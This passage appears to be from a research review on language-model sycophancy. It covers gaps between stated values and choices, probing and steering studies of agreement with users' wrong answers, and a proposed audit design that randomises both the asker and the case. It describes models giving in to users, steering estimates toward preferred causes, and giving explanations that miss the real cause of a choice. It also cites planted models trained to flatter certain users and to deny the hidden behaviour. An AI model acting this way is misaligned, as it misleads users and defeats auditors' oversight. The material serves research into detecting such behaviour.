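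In another scenario, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it played Peter and the higher earner when it played Kate. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender. The general question had asked whether people in general put looks before money, so a choice made as Kate doesn't contradict the model's answer. The difference between Peter's and Kate's choices is more informative, because it suggests that gender influenced the model's decisions.

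### When models may decline to choose

The gap also depends on whether the researcher lets a model avoid choosing. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested this on 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026). Each model compared 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract, and then chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas that set those values against each other. The researchers ranked the values from the abstract answers and again from the choices, then correlated the two rankings.

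When the models had to pick a side in both tests, the correlation between the two varied widely from model to model. Allowing "equal preference" or "depends" as answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation for many models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these neutral answers before ranking the values, so only comparisons in which a model picked a side counted. Part of the apparent gap had therefore come from forcing models to choose between values when they had no clear preference.

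When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models answered neutrally almost every time, which left few choices for building a ranking. A model that answers "depends" both in the abstract and in the dilemmas is consistent, but this method can't detect that. A correlation near zero may therefore mean only that the model rarely chose a side.

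Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking of values into its instructions before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring choices into line with the ranking, and the correlation between the two fell for the Claude models. The result suggests that the gap doesn't come only from models lacking a reminder of their stated values.

### Short answers and long ones

The values a model expresses can also differ between short and long answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) gave five families of small models everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In the short version, the model picked an action, and the researchers inferred which of 301 values it favoured from the values attached to each action. In the long version, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, most important first, and the researchers inferred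 its values from their order.

The values inferred from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Answers with 10 and 20 arguments also agreed better with each other than with those containing five. Post-training made the models somewhat more consistent.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. The dataset supplied the values for the short answers, while GPT-4o assigned them to the arguments in the long ones. Noise also limits how well any two measures can agree:

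highest expected correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the correlation a measure would have with itself if repeated. If reliability were 0.5 in both formats, the correlation between them would be only 0.5 even if the model's values were identical in both. The experiment did not vary who was asking, so the weak correlations are evidence of unstable measurement or of values that depend on the format.

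### Advice follows stated preferences more closely than performance does

Stated preferences sometimes predict behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs for *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In separate sessions, users asked the models which of two recipients to give money to. The ranking from the advice closely matched the ranking from the stated preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

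However, the two questions are very similar, and the request for advice described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Refusals are a more independent test. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Some of this could be because models both rank controversial recipients lower and are reluctant to discuss them.

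Preferences predicted task performance much less well. When a correct answer to a reading question would win money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences made no detectable difference to performance.

### Effort as a test of preference

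*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, first chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. A ranking fitted to these choices predicted new ones with 94% accuracy on average, so the preferences were consistent.

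Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

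The same procedure also tested three cues that might affect quality for other reasons: telling the model to make a maximum effort, calling it a "world-class" instead of a "skilled" writer, and describing a harmful outcome, such as support for a cause that models learn to reject in post-training. A share of 50% in the table means the judges chose both versions equally often, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version | 95% interval |
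|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Effort instruction against no instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" role against "skilled" role | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made almost no difference to quality. The top of the interval is only 3.6 points above chance, less than a seventh of the effect of the effort instruction. Larger gaps in preference didn't produce larger differences in quality, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Judges tended to favour longer texts, and the effort instruction lengthened the failure reports by about 66 words, while preferred outcomes added fewer than five words to the essays, abstracts or reports.

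Some readers asked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. The effort instruction rules this out for most tasks, because it improved on a baseline prompt that the preferred outcomes did not beat (48.6%). Others suspected that the models recognized that the competition was invented. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the writing, and that the models rarely expressed such doubts in their reasoning. This only partly answers the objection, because a model can write worse after reading about a bioweapon without believing that anyone will fund it. The harmful outcomes also came from a list of generally harmful causes, so their effect shows that an outcome can change the writing, but not that a model's own ranking of outcomes does.

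Another reader cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that preferences drive behaviour. Five models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, then tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. Their ratings also correlated with judged performance at 0.33 to 0.41. But the tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion, and Ackerman pointed out that a model may simply give higher ratings to tasks it can do well. When Nahum and colleagues kept the task fixed, encouragement such as a promised reward of $1,000 improved performance only for some models, while telling models the task was meaningless made performance worse.

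Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured through paired choices needn't be a safety concern. That conclusion is too broad if it covers a model's decisions as well as its effort. A model that values some nationalities' lives above others could do harm when it allocates aid, even if that preference never leads it to write a better essay.

### Preferences that affect which answer a model gives

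Stated preferences predicted behaviour much better when the model could steer the outcome. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), models rated 100 leisure activities and were then asked, in new sessions, to choose between two "completely at random". GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it chose each activity. When the model had access to a clock, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because it often checked the time before deciding which activity that time would select. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

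GPT-5.5 may have chosen activities based on their expected benefit to the user. Betley and colleagues tested this by also collecting ratings of each activity's benefit to the user, which correlated with the choices almost as strongly as the preference ratings did (0.80). When they held one set of ratings constant, the other still predicted the choices (0.49 for preference and 0.40 for benefit). Some of the model's apparent preferences could therefore reflect expected benefit to the user.

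In another test, a user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's usual answer, so a model that ignored the bet would favour each cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the good cause about 90% of the time. In a version where the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend picked the charity, the Claude models still favoured the user, but less strongly.

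These results fit with Zhou and Ackerman's if preferences mainly affect which answer a model gives, not how well it writes. A model can produce the outcome it prefers just by naming an activity or raising an estimate, but to win a competition it has to write a better text throughout. Betley and colleagues also found that models retried a failing money transfer more often for some recipients than for others. This looks like effort, but each retry is also a choice between continuing and stopping. The explanation is tentative because the transfer experiment was exploratory and the two studies tested different models.

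### Which gaps point to the audience

Among these results, only the Claude models' tilt towards the user is direct evidence that the person asking matters, and it appeared in the models' estimates, not in a gap between their stated preferences and their choices. Such a gap is evidence that a model is adjusting to its audience when it changes with the asker while the case stays the same. Suppose a model tells a trade unionist 90% of the time, and a recruiter at an elite firm 50% of the time, that employers should ignore which university a candidate attended, but picks the Oxford graduate 60% of the time for both. Then only its stated position depends on the asker. If its choices also changed, the audience would be affecting its decisions too. If neither changed, the gap would have another cause, such as a principle too general to settle the case.

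Some gaps are suggestive but don't meet that test. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in tests designed to measure preferences than in strategic games. We would expect this if the dedicated tests made the desirable answer obvious. But games also require a model to predict the other player's moves, which could change its choices even if social desirability had no effect on them.

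A close match between stated positions and choices also doesn't rule out that a model is adapting to who is asking. Slama and colleagues' preference questions and requests for advice both revealed little about the user, so the models may have imagined the same user in both cases and tailored their answers to that user.

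## Can measurements inside the model show whether the user's view decided the answer?

Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change some of them. This might show whether a user's opinion decided the answer, without the need to rely on the model's self-reports.

### Reading activations and changing them

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, its *activations*. Each layer adds to these lists, using attention heads to carry information between tokens and feed-forward blocks to transform each token's list separately. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final token to give every possible next token a score, or *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities.

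A *linear probe* tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. To build a probe for "the user is conservative", a researcher would record the activations h at one layer for many prompts, label each prompt, and fit a weight for every number in the list:

probability of "conservative" = σ(w · h + b)

w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ maps that sum to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new prompts, the information is present at that layer, but later layers may not use it. A model given a prompt that says "I'm a conservative" probably encodes that fact somewhere in its activations even if it gives everyone the same answer.

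To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. Steering adds a multiple α of a direction w to the activations at one layer:

h_steered = h + α · w

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to test whether its answers change. The direction is often the difference between two averages, such as the mean activations when the model agrees with the user and when it disagrees. In an invented example with two activations, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) give the direction (2, 0), and adding half of it moves (1.5, 1) to (2.5, 1). If the answers change, the direction can affect behaviour. But adding a large multiple of the direction may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself, so the effect of steering may differ from the direction's effect in a particular conversation.

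*Activation patching* uses only activations that the model itself produced. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, for example with and without the user's opinion, and copies the activations at one point from the first run into the second. If the original answer returns, that point carried the effect of the opinion. Let D be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the user's answer:

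share restored = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

If D is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the original preference.

### Separating agreement from praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) examined whether agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user share an internal mechanism. In a typical prompt, the user wrote "I believe 18-12 = 5" and asked for the answer. The researchers called a reply of 5 sycophantic agreement, and a reply of 6 to a user who claimed 6 genuine agreement. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion.

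In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, although it rose again somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise differed from both throughout. The researchers then steered along each direction in turn:

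| Model | Direction | Average change in the target behaviour (points) | Average of the largest change in another behaviour (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

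The averages cover all layers, including many where steering did little. Each behaviour therefore responds to its own direction in at least some layers. A model that praises less may still agree with falsehoods as often as before.

However, the unsteered model almost never accepted a false claim in this test, because the researchers had kept only questions it could answer. The steering therefore created sycophantic agreement and did not remove any that had arisen by itself. On harder questions about popular misconceptions, where the model accepted the user's error 49.8% of the time, the effects were less selective, and steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other. In long conversations, it made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for steering towards genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering made the model change sides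 more often by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10 more times).

The labels also depend on whether the user's claim was correct, not on why the model agreed. A model that gives the correct answer, 6, only because the user did is still labeled as agreeing genuinely. Since the two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the claim is true, a probe that separates them may be detecting false claims rather than deference to the user.

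### When the user's answer takes the lead

To find where inside a model the user's opinion changes the answer, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions along with a wrong opinion from the user. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions they couldn't answer on their own, where following the user is more reasonable.

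The researchers studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama, no answer led in the early layers. When the user gave no opinion, the correct answer pulled ahead in the middle and later layers. When the user gave one, the user's answer led by about layer 19 of 32, and the correct answer never gained a strong lead. The paper's title is slightly misleading, because the logit lens doesn't show the model settling on the correct answer and then switching to the user's.

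Patching in activations from a run without the user's opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. But the researchers patched layer 32, the last one, where the activations nearly determine the answer. The result confirms that the two runs end differently, but it is little evidence of where the difference began.

In the same study, users presented themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, which changed agreement by no more than 4.4 points in any model. At layer 32 of Llama, the last layer, the average activations for the three levels largely overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997. This overlap doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models don't encode expertise internally, because by the last layer the model is about to output a letter, and it mostly outputs the same one for all three users. An earlier layer may well distinguish experts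 from beginners, and the model may not act on the difference. Similarly, GPT-5.4 could name the more reliable source in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but this hardly affected its choice.

### Attention heads that respond to doubt

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, show how far apart reading and changing a behaviour can be. They had Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions, replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and recorded how often a correct answer became an incorrect one. A probe on the residual stream at layer 15 of Gemma identified these flips with 99.6% accuracy. They then steered along the directions that the probes had learned, in different parts of the network:

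| Intervention | Correct answers that flipped, Gemma | Correct answers that flipped, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

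Steering Gemma's residual stream, where the probe was nearly perfect, didn't reduce the flips. Steering the attention heads reduced them in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. If the test set had about 164 questions, as the percentages suggest, Gemma went from 35 flips in 86 correct answers to 31 in 90, which could easily be chance. Llama went from 44 in 85 to 21 in 84, which is unlikely to be chance.

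The model may also still use the information in the residual stream, despite the failure there. A probe is trained to separate two groups of examples, and later layers may read the same information along a different direction.

The selected heads attended mostly to the user's expression of doubt and to the model's own apology. Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a direction that earlier research had linked to truthfulness. This improved its accuracy but hardly changed how often it gave in to the user.

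### When the text gives away as much as the activations

A probe's accuracy means little if the words of the reply already reveal what it detects. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tested for this while looking for the sentences at which reasoning models commit to a user's wrong suggestion. For each sentence, Duszenko had the model continue its reasoning 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it. If 16 of the continuations from before the sentence reached the correct answer and 4 of those from after it did, the sentence lowered the model's accuracy by 60 percentage points. Sentences that lowered accuracy by at least 50 points counted as *sycophantic anchors*. Rerunning the model from different points is an intervention, so it shows that the written reasoning affected the answer. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the anchors clustered between 5% and 15%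 of the way through the reasoning.

Duszenko then trained probes on the activations at the end of each sentence and compared them with a classifier that used only the words. For this comparison he lowered the threshold to 20 points. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Probe | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
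| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Only the Llama probe clearly found something that couldn't be detected from the text alone. On Falcon, the text-only classifier beat the probe by 8.7 points. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines two kinds of architecture, keeps the relevant information in components he didn't probe. That is possible, but the probe may also have been poor. His results for Falcon's layer 34 seem to conflict, since he reports 79.3% accuracy in one comparison and chance-level accuracy in his discussion.

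The probes scored 55 to 68% at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and 73 to 78% at the anchors. Duszenko infers that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. The continuations support this, but the low scores at the end of the prompt don't rule out an earlier influence, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

### From facts to opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tests whether results about facts carry over to opinions. In the factual conversations, the user made a false claim and the assistant corrected it. In the opinion conversations, the user gave a strong opinion, for example that mathematics is too abstract to be worth learning, and the assistant disagreed or took a neutral position. The user then objected, and Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the next reply.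 GPT-5 labelled a reply as sycophantic if it accepted the user's claim or endorsed the opinion as its own.

The table gives each classifier's AUROC:

| Classifier | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Text only | Facts | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
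| Probe trained on facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Text only | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Gemma's probes transferred well between facts and opinions, while Llama's lost much of their accuracy. Steering also transferred better in Gemma, where either direction changed either kind of sycophancy by 64 to 82 points. In Llama, the factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion direction changed it by 11. The opinion direction changed Llama's opinion sycophancy by 59 points, and the factual direction changed it by 19. A method that works on exam questions may therefore work much less well on opinions in some models.

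The steering results are better evidence than the probe results. Baez and colleagues read the activations after the reply had ended, and the text-only classifier did nearly as well as the probe, especially for Gemma. A probe at that point can succeed by detecting that the reply contains "You're right to push back", without detecting why the model gave in.

### The path from a stated opinion to the answer

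In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of a user's stated opinion inside three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used science and medicine exam questions that a model answered correctly without the user's opinion but got wrong when the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

When the answer changes from D to B between those two prompts, some of the internal differences relate to the user's opinion and others to writing B instead of D. To separate them, the researchers added a third prompt that gave no opinion and swapped the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one. The model again changed its answer from D to B, but this time B was correct.

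The researchers patched activations at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. In Llama, patching had almost no effect on the swapped-letter prompt before layer 17, then abruptly restored the original answer. On the opinion prompt, patching began to restore the answer around layer 12. So the user's opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer.

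Patching attention heads one at a time revealed two groups. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered about equally whether or not the prompt contained an opinion (the effects in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.85), so they probably retrieve whichever answer the model gives. Some earlier heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. When the researchers disabled a small set of these earlier heads in Llama, most of the sycophantic agreement disappeared and accuracy on plain questions barely changed. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread across more heads.

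Mostly the same heads carried the user's opinion when the setup changed. Eight of the ten most influential heads reappeared when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, when the user gave an opinion after the model had first answered correctly, and when the user described the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without naming it. But only four of the ten reappeared when the user just asked "Are you sure?". Some of the heads that mattered in that case encoded the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. Genadi and colleagues studied this kind of pushback, so the two studies probably describe partly different mechanisms.

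A researcher can learn whether the user's opinion changed an answer by deleting the opinion and asking again, which is how Chen and colleagues chose their questions. Patching can also show how the opinion affected the answer and whether differently worded opinions act through the same internal pathway. It doesn't show why the model gave the opinion so much weight. Whether the model agrees to please the user or because it treats her opinion as evidence, it has to represent what she thinks. The source experiments described earlier found that deference to users and deference to other sources partly overlap inside models, so even tracing the pathway in detail may not separate these two explanations.

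### Less sycophancy or less agreement?

An intervention that makes a model agree less with false claims may also make it agree less with true ones. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, June 2026) checks for this by presenting both sides of each topic, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round", or "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. Buchan gave 25 such pairs to Llama-3-8B, with a prompt that cast the model as a friend in casual conversation and asked for a yes or no.

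On seven topics, the model agreed with both sides most of the time, with average agreement of 93%. Buchan calculated the difference between the average activations for disagreement and agreement at layer 8 and steered the model along it. At the highest strength that still gave coherent replies, agreement on these topics fell to 9%. Agreement with correct statements about settled facts, such as the Earth being round, fell from about 96% to 72%. His other summaries put this second drop at 14% and 20%, so its size is uncertain, but all of them report a drop.

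Steering along a random direction produced a gap of only 7 points between the two kinds of statement, compared with 75 for the chosen direction, so the chosen direction specifically affected shallow agreement. But a test using only false claims would not have shown the damage, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

Buchan also found that the two kinds of agreement occupied largely different parts of the activation space at layer 8, but his steering direction overlapped almost equally with both. He describes the distinction as one that can be read from the activations but not steered with this method. Vennemeyer and colleagues did steer the two separately, possibly because they chose their examples differently. Their sycophantic direction contrasted false agreement with everything else, including true agreement. Buchan's contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, so it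 inevitably included a general tendency to say yes. Depth may matter too, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement separate only in later layers. But Buchan's result also held at layer 16, and steering at layer 24 had almost no effect.

The prompt mattered as much as the intervention. Without the friend role, agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% to 5%, so a general habit of saying yes can't explain the original figure. The role may have worked partly as an instruction to be agreeable. Steering also did more harm under the neutral prompt. A weaker push along the same direction cut agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a 3% loss under the friend prompt. Steering along a direction found in one kind of conversation may therefore have different side effects in another.

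### Political questions and the model's picture of the user

Most of these experiments need questions with a correct answer. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a model's agreement with a conservative about the minimum wage is genuine or sycophantic. Testing the model with users on both sides helps somewhat, because a model that supports a wage increase with one user and opposes it with another is following at least one of them, whichever policy is better. This doesn't help when the model agrees with only one user, since it may hold that position or may have assumed that the asker does.

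Labels taken from behaviour can also be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher collects 1,000 replies to conservatives and labels the 600 that oppose a minimum wage increase as "tailored". If the model would have opposed the increase for any user in 450 of those cases, three quarters of the positive examples are mislabelled. A probe trained on these labels could learn to detect opposition to the increase rather than tailoring, and still score well on new replies labelled the same way. The researcher could instead label a reply as tailored only if it changes when the cue about the user is removed, but answers also vary by chance, so each prompt would need repeated runs.

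A probe for the user's politics may only be recovering words in the prompt, such as "conservative Republican". If the user reveals his politics indirectly, a successful probe would show that the model has inferred them, but not that the inference affects its answers. In Timoneda's conversations, GPT-5.5 could place users in the right political order and still didn't adjust its answers on gun control. To test whether the inference affects an answer, a researcher would have to copy the activations that represent a conservative user's politics into a progressive's conversation and see whether the answer about wages changed. Even a clear change might mean that the model had taken the user's politics as a role to play.

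All of these methods require access to a model's weights. These researchers steered or patched models with at most about 30 billion parameters, and even models of similar size handled opinions differently. An auditor can't assume that GPT-5 or Claude works like Llama-3.1-8B, and she can study those systems only through their outputs unless the developer grants access.

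## How would one study separate the two, and what would it leave unsettled?

An auditor who can see only a model's outputs can still vary both who is asking and the case the model is given. Most experiments so far have varied only one of these. Törnberg and Schimmel changed the asker and kept the same questions, while Freedman and Toni changed the attributes of the case but did not vary the asker. A researcher who randomises both in one experiment can find out whether the asker changes the model's choices, its stated reasons, or both.

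### Randomising the asker and the case

Suppose a model has to say which of two minimum-wage proposals a state should approve. Each proposal's attributes vary at random: the size of the increase, local unemployment, how soon the increase takes effect, and the sponsor's party. The opening sentence introduces the asker as a progressive or a conservative, also at random, so any consistent difference between the model's choices for the two askers must come from that introduction.

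The prompt should also state a fixed goal, such as raising the incomes of low-paid workers over five years. Otherwise the model may reasonably assume that the two askers want different things from the policy. This problem affects the closest existing study, the hotel-room experiment by Reusens and colleagues. GPT-4o's choices implied that access to the hotel's club was worth HK$1,349 a night when the prompt didn't describe the user, HK$160 for a student and HK$12,730 for a business traveller. But the prompt told the model to decide on the user's behalf, and it said that the business traveller's company would pay for everything and wanted a comfortable stay, so a good travel agent would also have changed the booking.

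The last figure is also about four times the price of the most expensive room in the study. Such estimates are divided by the weight on price, so they become very large when price has little effect on the choices.

A cue can also suggest things it doesn't mention. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, a 2026 paper on models that simulate users, warns that stating one trait can shift a model's responses on other traits. The word "conservative" may similarly suggest an older or more religious asker. Researchers can state the asker's age, job and region, randomise those too, and word the political cue in many ways so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

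The experiment also needs placebo cues, details about the asker that are irrelevant to the question, such as being left-handed. If those cues change the choices as much as the political ones do, the model is reacting to personal detail in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar check, using the same 3,298 test prompts with no user profile, a matching profile and a mismatched one.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) retested 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic answers under 20 personalisation conditions. It attributed 57.8% of the cases to a general tendency and only 5.5% to a specific profile. Yet reversing the preference in the user's profile flipped 94.8% of the answers to the opposite side. Both results can hold if many different profiles make a model agreeable and the stated preference then determines what it agrees with.

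A study should collect the choice and the reason in separate conversations, because asking for a reason can change the choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested this on risky choices. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the choices of a perfectly rational decision-maker, and asking for a longer one often moved them back, but more than half of the reasoning models hardly changed.

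The model first chooses between two proposals without explaining its choice. In a new conversation, with the same asker and the same proposals, it divides 100 points among the attributes according to how much each one counts. Plunkett and colleagues separated choices from reports in the same way. But the model is then reporting in a different run from the one that produced the choice. Since answers vary between runs, comparing average points with the weights fitted to the choices is safer than matching individual cases.

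### A weight for each audience

The regression is the one used in choice experiments, with an extra term for each attribute:

log-odds of choosing A = b + c·s + (w₁ + v₁s)d₁ + (w₂ + v₂s)d₂ + (w₃ + v₃s)d₃ + (w₄ + v₄s)d₄

The variable s is +1 for a progressive asker and −1 for a conservative one, and each d is the difference between the proposals on one attribute. Each w is an attribute's weight averaged over the two askers. Each v is an *interaction*, which measures how far that weight moves from the average depending on the asker. The terms b and c capture any habit of picking option A. The asker's politics can't favour one proposal directly, since the same person is asking about both, so they matter only by changing the attributes' weights.

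Let d be 1 for the sponsor's party when a Democrat sponsors A and a Republican sponsors B. Suppose the weight is 0.8 and the interaction is 0.6:

- For a progressive, the weight is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.
- For a conservative, it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

If the proposals are otherwise equal and the model has no habit of picking A, it will choose the Democrat's proposal 80% of the time for the progressive and 55% for the conservative. A regression without the interaction would give a single weight of about 0.7, which is wrong for both.

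An interaction can also appear because the model decides more erratically for one asker, so the researcher should compare ratios of weights, as with the immigration choices. If unemployment has a weight of 1.0 for both askers, the sponsor's party counts 1.4 times as much as unemployment for the progressive and a fifth as much for the conservative, so the model's priorities have changed. If every weight were instead halved for one asker, the ratios would stay the same and so would the priorities.

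With 1,000 different pairs and moderately uncertain choices, the standard error of this interaction would be about 0.1, so an effect of 0.6 would be easy to detect. Detecting an interaction of 0.1 reliably would take around 8,000 pairs.

### Four possible outcomes

The researcher can now check whether the stated reasons and the weights each change with the asker.

| Stated reasons | Fitted weights | What the result supports |
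|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | The decision basis doesn't depend on these askers |
| Move | Stay | The model fits its explanation to the asker, but not its choices |
| Stay | Move | The asker affects the choices, and the explanation doesn't reflect this |
| Move | Move | The asker affects both, and the explanation may or may not be accurate |

The first outcome doesn't show that the stated reasons are true. A model could tell everyone that unemployment mattered most while always choosing by party, so researchers still have to compare the points with the weights.

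The third outcome is the most serious for anyone who audits models by reading their explanations, because the explanations would look consistent. A model may not be able to report the influence, so this outcome isn't evidence of deliberate concealment.

In the fourth case, if the model gives the sponsor's party more points when a progressive asks, and its weight on party also rises, its report has followed the change. If it instead cites pay to the progressive and jobs to the conservative while only its weight on party changes, each asker gets an explanation that suits them but misses the cause.

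"Stay" also needs a definition. An interaction of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.1 isn't significantly different from zero, but it is compatible with a true value of 0.2. Researchers should decide in advance the largest shift they will ignore, then collect enough choices to rule out anything larger.

### Testing the design on models with known answers

To test the design, researchers could train preferences into a model, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and add a sensitivity to the asker. They would draw every w and v at random, generate choices from the formula, and fine-tune a model on those choices with the asker cues included. An analyst who doesn't know the values of w and v would then try to recover them. Some models should have interactions of zero, to show how often the method finds an asker effect where there is none. Others should learn to give reasons that change with the asker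 while their choices stay the same, so that the tests cover all four outcomes.

No study seems to have done all of this. The closest is *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours that researchers use to compare auditing tools. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which reproduces its training method, gives the instruction for one of these behaviours. If a user claims to do AI safety research at Anthropic, the model should give only positive feedback and sound optimistic about the future of AI. Researchers at other companies get its normal, more nuanced feedback. A second stage of training teaches such models to deny having a hidden behaviour when a user presses them. The feedback behaviour was deliberately trained to depend on who is asking, but it has no attribute weights, so it can't show whether a regression would recover an interaction of 0.6.

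Success on planted models might also not carry over to ordinary ones, because planted preferences may be easier to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) trained models to have race, gender or age biases in clinical decisions and had an auditing agent look for them. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often audits based on outputs alone succeeded (correlation 0.79). *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that simple methods, such as asking a model about its surprising beliefs, can reveal implanted false facts, and recommends that the training documents never describe the fact as surprising. Planting preferences through choices alone, with no written description of them, should reduce this problem.

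### Many rules fit the same answers

Even a perfect estimate of the two weights leaves open how much of each belongs to the model and how much to its audience. All three accounts below give a weight of 1.4 for progressives and 0.2 for conservatives:

| Account | Model's own weight on party | Adjustment for a progressive | Adjustment for a conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate preference, adjusted for both | 0.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
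| Strong preference, weakened for conservatives | 1.4 | 0 | −1.2 |
| No preference, only guesses about the asker | 0 | +1.4 | +0.2 |

The regression reports the numbers in the first row because of how it codes the askers. If it coded progressives as 0 and conservatives as 1, it would report the numbers in the second row. More choices would make the 1.4 and the 0.2 more precise without favouring any row. The third row looks implausible, because a conservative is unlikely to want the Democrat's proposal, but the model may guess badly what a conservative wants.

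Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem in general. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes this point about irrational agents. An agent that bends its choices to please others is a similar case, because its behaviour doesn't directly reveal its preferences.

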